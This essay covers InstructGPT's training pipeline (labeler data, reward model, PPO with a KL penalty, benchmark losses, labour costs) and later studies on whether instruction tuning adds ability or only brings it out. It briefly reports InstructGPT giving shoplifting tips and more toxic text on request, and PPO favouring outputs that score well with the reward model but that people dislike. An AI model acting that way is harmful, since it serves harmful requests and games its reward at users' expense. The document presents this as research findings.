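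In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike write that users could coax GPT-3 into doing tasks with "carefully engineered text prompts". They blame GPT-3's false and offensive outputs partly on its training objective. Saving people the work of prompting was related to their stated motive but was not the motive itself.

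Some of GPT-3's outputs in the paper's appendix show the mismatch. Given a definition of "serendipity" and a request for a sentence using the word, GPT-3 produced three more definitions, each followed by the same request. Given a recipe for stuffed zucchini and a request for a shopping list based on it, GPT-3 wrote the recipe's next step, the baking time. InstructGPT wrote a proper sentence for the first request. For the second, it also gave the baking time, but then it listed the ingredients, with made-up quantities.

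### Collecting the first instructions

OpenAI wanted to train a model on the requests people really make. Its customers were already sending GPT-3 plenty of text, but this included few plain instructions because GPT-3 handled those badly. Labelers, the contractors OpenAI hired to write and judge answers, therefore had to write the first instructions themselves.

Labelers made up the tasks for some of these prompts and based others on the uses people had described when applying for access to GPT-3. For a third kind, they wrote an instruction, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet", and K pairs of inputs and answers. The team turned each set into K training cases by asking for one answer at a time and putting the other K − 1 pairs in the prompt as examples. Much of the early data that taught GPT-3 to follow instructions therefore consisted of few-shot prompts.

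OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on this material and offered it in the Playground, a web page where customers could try out models. Customers wrote instructions because this model accepted them, and a notice said that OpenAI might use their prompts for training. The team removed personal details and near-duplicates, took at most about 200 prompts from any one customer, and never put the same customer's prompts in both the training and test sets.

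### Three training steps

About 40 contractors labelled the data. OpenAI hired them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI after a screening test. The test measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers'. Training had three steps, each with its own set of prompts.

| Step | Training prompts | From labelers | From customers | What labelers added |
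|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Supervised fine-tuning is ordinary fine-tuning on the labeler-written answers. The 12,725 prompts cover fewer than 12,725 tasks because the team often made several prompts from one instruction by sampling different examples.

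The team trained the models for 16 passes through this data, even though after one pass the models were already getting worse at predicting answers they had not seen, which is normally a reason to stop. The further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. This mismatch between predicting text well and giving good answers is a small example of the paper's general complaint.

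In the second step, labelers ranked several outputs for the same prompt from best to worst. The team then trained a reward model, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights whose last layer produces a single number instead of token probabilities. This number, r(x, y), estimates how much labelers would like output y as a response to prompt x. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. For one prompt, training minimises

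loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the output the labeler preferred in a pair, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.

As an invented example, suppose the reward model gives the preferred output a score of 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the model in effect predicts a 69% chance that a labeler prefers the first output. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If training widens the difference to 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the original scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding 5 to both scores would not change it. The team fixed the offset by setting the average score of the labeler-written answers to zero.

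The reward model predicted labelers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy when it had trained on rankings from those labelers, and 69.6% accuracy when it had not. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the model had little room to improve.

The third step is the reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model receives a customer's prompt and writes a response, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) then adjusts the weights in small steps so that responses with high scores become more probable. No person looks at these responses. In full, the team maximised

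E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here π is the model in training, π_SFT is the supervised model it started from, z is a passage of pretraining text, and E stands for an average.

The term with β = 0.02 penalizes the new model for moving away from the supervised model, based on the KL divergence that context distillation also uses. If a response has 50 tokens and the new model gives each one a probability about 22% higher than the supervised model did, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the whole response is about 10, and the penalty is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. A response that the reward model scores at 1.2 then counts as 1.0. The reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments, so without the penalty PPO can favour responses that score well but that people dislike. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with β = 0 and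 to models trained with β = 2.

The last term, with γ = 27.8, is next-token prediction on GPT-3's original training text. The team considered this objective misaligned but included it in the new training objective because of the models' results on public benchmarks.

### An hour's search for a few-shot prompt

For their main test, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers compare responses to requests from customers who had contributed no training data. One of the models compared was GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix, a piece of text placed before every request to make GPT-3 treat the request as an instruction. Two of the researchers, RL and DA, competed to find the best prefix. Each spent an hour trying out prefixes on GPT-3 and submitted two. One of DA's won because it gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on a separate set of prompts.

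Labelers preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time (±4). They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights, to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. Jan Leike, one of the project's two leaders, later wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the small model beat the large GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had the prefix.

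Two hours' work on the prefix closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, measured on the logarithmic scale that the reward model uses. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time without the prefix and 71% of the time with it, which correspond to odds of 5.7 to 1 and 2.4 to 1. This calculation is rough because it assumes that labelers judge all responses on a single scale.

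Supervised fine-tuning did better than the prefix, and reinforcement learning did better still, with InstructGPT beating the supervised model 73% of the time. PPO may not account for all of that margin, because the supervised model had learned mostly from prompts that labelers made up, while the later steps used mostly customers' requests. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a researcher's reaction to the paper, lists separating the effects of the algorithm and the preference data as an open problem.

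### Was the comparison fair to GPT-3?

The test favoured GPT-3 in one respect, because the team used the reward model to choose the prefix. That model had been trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and ordinary users have nothing like it. Perez, Kiela and Cho had objected to this kind of hidden help.

In other respects the test put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Two hours is a short time to look for a prefix compared with the months that went into the training, and other people might have found a better one. More importantly, the same prefix was used for every request, whether it was for a story, a summary or a list of books. Like Anthropic's 14 conversations, it prompted the model to behave like an assistant, but it couldn't show what a good answer to a particular task looks like. Few-shot prompting in the GPT-3 paper used examples of the task at hand. The 71% figure therefore applies only to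 general-purpose prefixes, and a user with ten good examples of their own task can't use it to decide whether to switch models.

The test requests also came from people using an early InstructGPT, who had learned to write for that model. To address this, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of these contain examples or a cue to draw out the right continuation. The paper's illustrative prompts, which the researchers wrote to resemble real ones, include a list of companies with their categories and a passage followed by "I rephrased it for him in plain terms that a second grader could understand:". The team left out the prefix in this comparison because customers had already adapted their prompts to GPT-3.

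The results were not significantly different, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than on the other prompts. This is better evidence than the competition between two researchers, because it uses prompts that paying users had written for their own purposes. However, the win rates combine prompts that contain careful examples with bare instructions like "Name some rare gems". The labelers who judged the outputs also had to guess what each customer wanted, which is unclear for some prompts, such as a sentence about playing *Call of Duty* repeated four times.

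Labelers who had written none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the result doesn't depend on the taste of the people who wrote that data.

### Following instructions, including bad ones

Labelers also found that InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks that called for using only the information in the prompt, such as summarising. InstructGPT also kept more often to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs.

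Safety improved less. The team had the models finish sentences taken from the web and used an automatic tool to score the results for toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT's scores move in the direction the user asks for, while GPT-3's change little with the instruction. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 listed other questions, such as how to get an ex-girlfriend back, and InstructGPT offered tips on stealing.

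That behaviour reflects the team's choice to have labelers prioritize helpfulness to the user during training. In the final evaluation, labelers instead prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, which the team said were what it really cared about. The objective was to follow instructions "helpfully and safely", but the training dealt mainly with helpfulness.

Other faults also seem to come from the labelling. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model gave several possible reasons. The team thinks this happened because few training prompts contained false assumptions.

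### FLAN and T0 on customers' requests

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, one on about a million examples from the FLAN dataset and the other on about a million from the T0 dataset. They used the reward model to pick the best version from each training run. On customers' requests, both models did better than plain GPT-3, about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix, and worse than the model fine-tuned on fewer than 13,000 labeler-written answers. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

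The quantity of data can't explain this, and the FLAN model's reward score had stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. The team's main explanation is that public datasets contain the wrong tasks. Researchers build them around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and answering questions. Labelers sorted the customers' prompts by type:

| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Writing new text | 45.6% |
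| Questions without a source text | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Questions about a given text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

Classification and both kinds of question answering make up about 18% of requests, while writing and brainstorming make up 57%. The team also thought that public datasets lack the variety of inputs that real users provide.

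Each kind of training seems to work best on tests that resemble its data. InstructGPT had the advantage in this comparison because the test requests came from the same source as its training data. On held-out benchmark tasks in the format of *Super-NaturalInstructions*, the much smaller Tk-Instruct had beaten InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a model meant to follow the widest range of instructions should train on both kinds of data.

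### Losses on public benchmarks

The first models trained with PPO did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, a term Askell and colleagues had already used. Ouyang and colleagues worried that such losses would encourage people to keep using models that are more capable but less aligned.

Their remedy was the pretraining term in the objective. For every response the model wrote during reinforcement learning, it also trained on eight passages of GPT-3's original training data, which doubled the training time. The alternative of making the KL penalty 100 times stronger lowered the reward and did not restore the lost scores.

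The table gives results for the 175-billion-weight models with no examples in the prompt and with several. The prompts with examples contained 4 passages with their questions for the first two tests and 15 examples for the rest. SQuAD and DROP are reading tests scored by F1, translation is scored by BLEU, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-3, none | GPT-3, several | PPO without pretraining text, several | InstructGPT, none | InstructGPT, several |
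|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (version 2) | 64.3 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 59.9 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 15.2 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 80.7 | 82.0 |
| RTE (inference) | 56.3 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 76.5 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of what PPO had lost on SQuAD and translation. InstructGPT even outscored GPT-3 on HellaSwag and RTE.

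But the repair looks much more complete with examples in the prompt than without them. On DROP, InstructGPT scored little more than half as much as GPT-3 when neither had examples, and nearly caught up when both did. Examples probably help partly by showing the expected answer format. DROP answers are short phrases such as "25 to 44", and F1 penalises every extra word, so a model trained to write the full answers that readers prefer loses points without examples. Translation has no such short format, and InstructGPT stayed 3 points behind on it even with examples.

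These figures also allow a comparison that the prefix test left out, between GPT-3 with examples of the task and InstructGPT without any. GPT-3 scored higher on six of the eight benchmarks for which the paper gives scores with and without examples. People with a narrow task and a strict answer format could therefore still do better by writing examples for GPT-3 than by giving InstructGPT an instruction alone. For open-ended requests, which were most of what OpenAI's customers sent, labelers preferred InstructGPT.

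### Who did the work

With GPT-3, every user had to find a prompt that worked, write the examples and pay to process them on each call. With InstructGPT, OpenAI did much of this work during training, and all customers share the resulting weights.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model together took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a petaflop/s-day being a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, this kind of training was a better use of resources than a larger model.

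People's time cost more. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) puts the human feedback at about 20,000 hours. Geo News' *$15/hour contractors fuelling ChatGPT's power* later reported that pay for contractors who train OpenAI's models started at $15 an hour, without benefits. One of them, Savreux, is named in the InstructGPT paper's acknowledgements. If all 20,000 hours were paid at that rate, wages would have totalled $300,000.

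Users could collectively spend the same sum on examples fairly quickly. According to *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model*, a news item about the release, OpenAI charged between $0.0008 and $0.06 per thousand tokens, depending on the model. At the highest price, 1,000 tokens of examples add six cents to a call, or $300,000 over five million calls. At the lowest price, it would take 375 million calls to reach that sum. These estimates exclude the time users spent writing and testing their prompts.

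Leike roughly guesses in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that developing InstructGPT cost OpenAI 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, including researchers' time and software. The process took about nine months. He notes that most of this cost doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it matters less to a developer with a large model and many customers. The cost recurs because each new model has to go through the steps again, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could repeat them within three months by reusing data and code.

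Leike told a reporter that about half of the traffic on OpenAI's paid service already went through InstructGPT when the company made it the default in January 2022 (VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*). This is useful evidence because customers judge a model by their own needs, which labelers have to guess. But the models on sale were trained slightly differently from those in the paper, so customers' choices don't test exactly the same models.

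*Is Prompt Design Over?*, a post that a GPT-3 developer wrote about two weeks after the announcement, describes how the change affected users. Learning GPT-3 had essentially meant learning to design prompts, which the developer calls "tricking" the model into doing a task. Beginners could now get useful results without that skill. The developer expected prompt design to decline and somewhat regretted it. The post quotes Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president for product, who called prompt design "a little bit less of a thing now" than a year earlier. It still recommends the original GPT-3 if InstructGPT gives poor results even with a few examples in the prompt.

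InstructGPT gave some users less control over the model's answers. People who write few-shot examples decide what a good answer looks like, but with InstructGPT much of that decision passed to about 40 contracted labelers and the researchers who wrote their instructions. A habit the labelers rewarded, such as hedging, reached every customer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers, mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, do not represent everyone who uses the models. By August 2022, OpenAI had found that customers preferred InstructGPT on average, but that some considered it significantly less creative than the pretrained models. The company's tests on public benchmarks had not revealed this.

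In the announcement, OpenAI suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out by prompting. It reasoned that the training could teach the model little new because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. On that view, the labelers' work made GPT-3's existing abilities available to anyone who could state a request.

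## Whether instruction training adds ability or brings it out, 2023 to 2026

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" to OpenAI's suggestion that training "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Alignment, which in the paper means instruction tuning and RLHF, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In other words, a pretrained model can write in many styles, and alignment trains it to use the style of a helpful assistant. If so, a little training should be enough, and a good prompt should work nearly as well.

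Researchers disagree partly because "ability" can refer to whether a pretrained model can produce a good answer at all, how often it does so, or how much each answer costs. A model that solves a problem once in 20 tries has the ability in the first sense, but few users would be content with it.

### A thousand training examples

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with answers and used no reinforcement learning. They took 400 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 short stories from Reddit. They wrote 200 examples themselves and adapted 50 from *Super-NaturalInstructions*. The prompts vary widely, but the answers share the tone of a helpful assistant.

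Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. LIMA also beat a copy of the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 instructions.

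Increasing a 7-billion-parameter model's training data from Stack Exchange 16-fold barely changed ChatGPT's ratings of its answers. Conversation, however, improved with very little data. LIMA was trained only on single exchanges, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns when people chatted with it. After the team added 30 conversations to the training data, it failed in 1 of 46. Thirty conversations seem too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so this is some of the paper's best evidence that training brings out an ability the model already has.

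Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, because an unlucky choice of tokens or a hostile prompt could produce a weak answer. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts.

### Examples in place of training

*In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) put examples in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. For each new question, a program searched a set of 9,716 questions with answers and added about nine of the most similar to the prompt. GPT-4 judged the model's answers against those of text-davinci-003. The pretrained Llama 2 with 13 billion weights won 11.4% of the time without examples and 78.4% with them. Llama-2-chat, Meta's further-trained version of the model, won 84.1%. With randomly chosen examples, the pretrained model won 62.9%, so about three quarters of the gain came from showing it any good answers, whether or not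 the questions were similar.

The answers in the stock came from GPT-3.5, which had already had instruction training, so the prompt passed on some of the results of that training. The method also made refusals inconsistent. When a user asked for a brutal insult with swearing, the model declined in some samples and complied in others.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used one fixed prompt, URIAL, for every request. It contains general rules and three questions with answers. At 671 words, it is about a seventh as long as the assistant prompt Anthropic used in 2021. The answers are written like a chatbot's, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary. In one of them, the assistant declines to help torture a friend who stole money and instead offers other advice.

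OpenAI's models scored the responses to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and how engaging they were. The averages were:

| Pretrained model | No examples | With URIAL | Official trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Ordinary examples with plain answers raised the smallest model's score only to 3.18. The polish of URIAL's answers therefore accounts for most of its gain, at least when a chatbot is the judge. Lin and colleagues said that training may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

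The researchers had designed URIAL after comparing models token by token. Llama-2-chat wrote answers to 1,000 requests. At each position in those answers, the researchers gave the pretrained model the preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the pretrained model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens on which the two models differed were often words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". In one answer about a dog breed, both models chose the same tokens for "Chihuahua" and for the animal's size.

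Even at this level of agreement, a 200-token answer contains about 45 tokens that the pretrained model would have chosen differently. The pretrained model was also given the chat model's preceding words at each point, so it never had to find a good opening or plan the answer. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess. A weak program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the others to change, and how, can be very hard.

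### Training without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues found strong evidence that the change made by instruction training is simple. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on LIMA's answers with all the questions deleted, so the training data didn't show which answer belonged to which instruction. The model still followed instructions. In comparisons judged by a language model, its answers beat those of a copy fine-tuned on both questions and answers 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. Without any fine-tuning, the model won 2.4% of the time.

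To explain this, they checked whether a model gives the real answer to an instruction a higher probability than the answer to some other instruction. The pretrained Llama 2 did so in 80.4% of pairs and the instruction-trained one in 77.4%. The pretrained model already connects instructions with answers, but it gives other kinds of text even more probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a request for a tiramisu recipe the model gives a weight of 0.1 to another request, 0.001 to the recipe and 0.00001 to a cover letter. It will nearly always write another request. If training on answers alone multiplies the weight of every assistant-like answer by 1,000, the weights become 0.1, 1 and 0.01, and the model will write the recipe about 90% of the time.

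A model could follow instructions even when its fine-tuning data didn't contain the right kind of answer. One fine-tuned only on school maths problems wrote sensible replies to other requests, though it often ended them with the maths dataset's answer marker, and it won 23.7% of comparisons. A model fine-tuned on chess games, however, answered almost everything with chess moves.

Finally, the team wrote three rules by hand and used them to adjust the pretrained model's probabilities for each next token w:

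p(w | text) ∝ p_base(w | text) × p_rules(w | text)

The rules gradually raise the probability of stopping, lower the probability of repeating a token, and change the probabilities of 15 specific tokens by fixed amounts. With them, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons with the normally trained copy. None of these crude rules refers to the instruction, so it is remarkable that they work at all. The result is evidence that instruction following is easy to bring out, but much weaker evidence that it is easy to do well.

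### The gap that prompting leaves

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried URIAL on more models, including the pretrained version of GPT-4, which OpenAI doesn't offer to the public. They used MT-Bench, a test in which the model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, trained version | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, trained version |
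|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (version 0.1) | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL matched the official training on first answers only for the two older models in the top rows, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. For newer models the gap is large. The newer pretrained models score slightly higher with URIAL than the older ones, so the gap doesn't mean they had less ability to bring out. It is larger because the official training had improved much more.

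Part of URIAL's success also came from the settings for picking tokens. Lin and colleagues always picked the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. A later version of Mistral 7B scored about 6.6 on first answers with those settings and no examples, compared with 7.0 with URIAL. This fits the results of Hewitt and colleagues, whose rules also included a penalty for repetition. The trained version of Mistral did about equally well with every setting, a practical advantage of training that a comparison of best scores does not show.

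Adding more examples to the prompt closed some of the gap. Randomly chosen good examples raised scores until the prompt held between 10 and 30, and then scores levelled off. Three extra examples picked by a search raised Llama 3.1 8B's MT-Bench score for first answers from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for Meta's instruction-trained version. But the search picked the examples that most improved the MT-Bench score, so this result overstates how much extra examples help.

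The answers in the examples also had to match their questions. When Zhao and colleagues paired each of the six example questions with the answer to the next one, Llama 3.1's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13. Min and colleagues had found that random labels lowered scores by only a few points in classification, so their result doesn't carry over to open-ended requests. Leaving out the questions and keeping the answers lowered the score only to 6.98, which resembles the effect of training on answers alone.

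For a fairer test, the team used the same question-and-answer pairs either as examples in the prompt or as training data. With a small number of high-quality pairs, the two methods did almost equally well on first answers. Fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-up questions, and the prompted models did worse on these than they did with no examples. The pairs contained no follow-ups, and the prompted models seem to have copied that pattern too closely. Examples that included a follow-up raised Llama 3.1's follow-up score from 5.31 to at most 6.71, still a point below the fine-tuned version.

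### Skills that improve with more training data

The hypothesis implies that a small number of training examples should exhaust what fine-tuning can do. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Scores kept rising, roughly according to

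P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D the number of training examples and b a constant for each model and task. If b were 4, for instance, a score would double with 16 times as much data. The formula must break down eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

GPT-4o sorted the models' mistakes. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept declining.

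They also trained two copies of Llama 3 8B, one on LIMA's data and the other on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it chose the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%. A judge that favours wrong answers in a pleasant style will exaggerate how much style matters. Han, Lin and colleagues, and Hewitt and colleagues all relied on similar judges.

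Another of their experiments separates knowing facts from using them. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's pretraining and asked two-step questions about them, such as "Who is the father of Spotify's most-streamed artist of 2023?" With the relevant event in the prompt, the pretrained model got 34% right, while a copy first trained on older two-step questions got 71%. The training contained none of the new events, so it must have improved how the model uses information.

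Training could still be bringing out a skill that the pretrained model has but seldom uses. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate superficial knowledge from the rest by changing only the last step of the network, which converts its internal state into token scores. They counted whatever this achieved as superficial. It was enough to make answers safe and free of abuse, but it left a gap on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The result depends on their definition, and it's hard to see why a skill should count as new just because bringing it out takes a change deeper in the network.

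### Reproducing a chat model's answers

If instruction training adds nothing, a pretrained model with the right prompt should be able to write the same answers as the trained one. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested this on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights. They measured similarity as the number of word stems that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either, so 1 means identical vocabulary. Two answers from Llama-2-chat to the same open-ended question had an average similarity of 0.34, while the prompted pretrained model's answers averaged 0.33 when compared with the chat model's. On a set of controversial questions, the figures were 0.36 and 0.31 respectively.

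The pretrained model's answers were almost as close to the chat model's answers as those were to each other. But the prompt contained the chat model's answers to other questions and a summary of its answer to the same question. The pretrained model's figure also counts only the closest of five tries, while the chat model's is an average. The experiment shows that the pretrained model can produce such answers, but not that a user who doesn't already have the answer could get them from it.

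Lake and colleagues also found that after training, chat answers vary less from one sample to the next, but each is longer and often combines points that the pretrained model makes only across several samples. What the chat model left out was mostly unhelpful.

### Twenty tries at a problem

In January 2026, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues reported in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that pretrained models often beat their instruction-trained versions. They compared models with up to a trillion weights on GSM8K and on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations. All the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved under pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of 20 answers is right.

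| Model | Version | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, 8 examples | MedCalc, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Pretrained | 90.8 | 95.4 | 51.7 |
| | Trained | 58.2 | 91.5 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Pretrained | 96.6 | 97.1 | 63.0 |
| | Trained | 69.9 | 95.8 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K2 | Pretrained | 98.9 | 97.9 | 76.2 |
| | Trained | 67.6 | 95.8 | 70.1 |

Pass@20 favours models whose answers vary. If each try has an independent chance p of being right, the chance of at least one success is

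1 − (1 − p)²⁰

Suppose one model has a 20% chance of solving any problem on each try, while another always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest. A user who asks once is much better off with the second model. With 20 tries per problem, the first model solves 98.8% of problems at least once, on average, while the second still solves 60%.

Munjal and colleagues widened this difference by sampling the two kinds of model differently. The pretrained models' 20 answers each began with a different token. The team sampled the trained models at a temperature of 0.05, which almost always picks the most probable token, so many of their 20 answers were probably nearly identical. The trained models also had to write their answers in a strict data format, while a small language model extracted the pretrained models' answers from ordinary text. The team left a comparison with identical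 sampling for later.

The format probably explains much of the gap on GSM8K. A model with a trillion weights can probably solve more than two-thirds of school maths problems, and Kimi K2's trained version recovered 28 points when the prompt contained examples. The MedCalc results also need checking, because the tables list identical scores in six of seven categories for the pretrained versions of two different 3-billion-weight models.

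The experiment supports the view that large pretrained models can already solve most of these problems, but it gives little information about how often a single answer is right. Twenty tries are useful when a program can check the results, as with code that has tests, but someone who needs a drug dose cannot tell which of the 20 answers is right.

### Instruction data in pretraining

All of these comparisons assume that a pretrained model has had no instruction training, which is doubtful for recent models. Some developers mix instructions and answers into the pretraining data, and the web now contains a lot of chatbot output. A model pretrained on thousands of such exchanges may answer a request well because it has, in effect, already had some instruction training.

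In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and Cvrček compared how well pretrained and instruction-trained models keep up an author's style. They could not rule out that Llama and Mistral had learned from other models' outputs, so they used OpenAI's davinci-002 for a cleaner comparison. They liken it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of radioactive fallout.

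Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiments on an early version of OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data in its pretraining. Training on answers alone gave a 43.7% win rate, nearly the same as for Llama 2. This is the best available evidence that their result doesn't depend on instruction data in pretraining, although some chatbot text could have entered OLMo's web data by accident.

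A commenter in rpglover64's forum thread *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model* (2023) pointed out that GPT-3, which is older than ChatGPT, would answer a question if the prompt marked it with "Q:" and "A:". It would then repeat itself and make up more questions. Much of the ability to answer questions was evidently there before any chatbot text, but it was unreliable.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

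Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to state the claim precisely enough to test. They define the complexity of a task T, for a target score δ and a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with θ ≥ δ }

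The program includes any prompt, training data or new weights that it uses. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a very short program is enough for many hard tasks if it can call a pretrained model. Prompting, light fine-tuning and training on a few examples are then all ways of finding short programs, so their results can be compared on one scale.

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the team built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. They used the model itself to compress the text, so predictable text takes fewer bits to store. A token that the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit.

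The three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K by themselves. The largest, Olmo 3 with 32 billion weights, reached 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) and 78.4% with one of 151 kilobytes. Much longer programs hardly improved on that. Prompts worked best as the shortest programs, small training sets as medium-length ones, and added weights as the longest.

The team then compared versions of the same model before and after instruction training. The pretrained Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%. After instruction training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the score. By this measure, the training mostly makes existing skill easier to reach.

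But the training also raised the best score the team could find. For SmolLM3, the smaller model, that score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, which is hard to describe as a change of style. The team may have missed better programs for the pretrained model, so the gain doesn't prove that the training added something new. The training data for both models also included problems from GSM8K's training set, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say may partly explain the effect.

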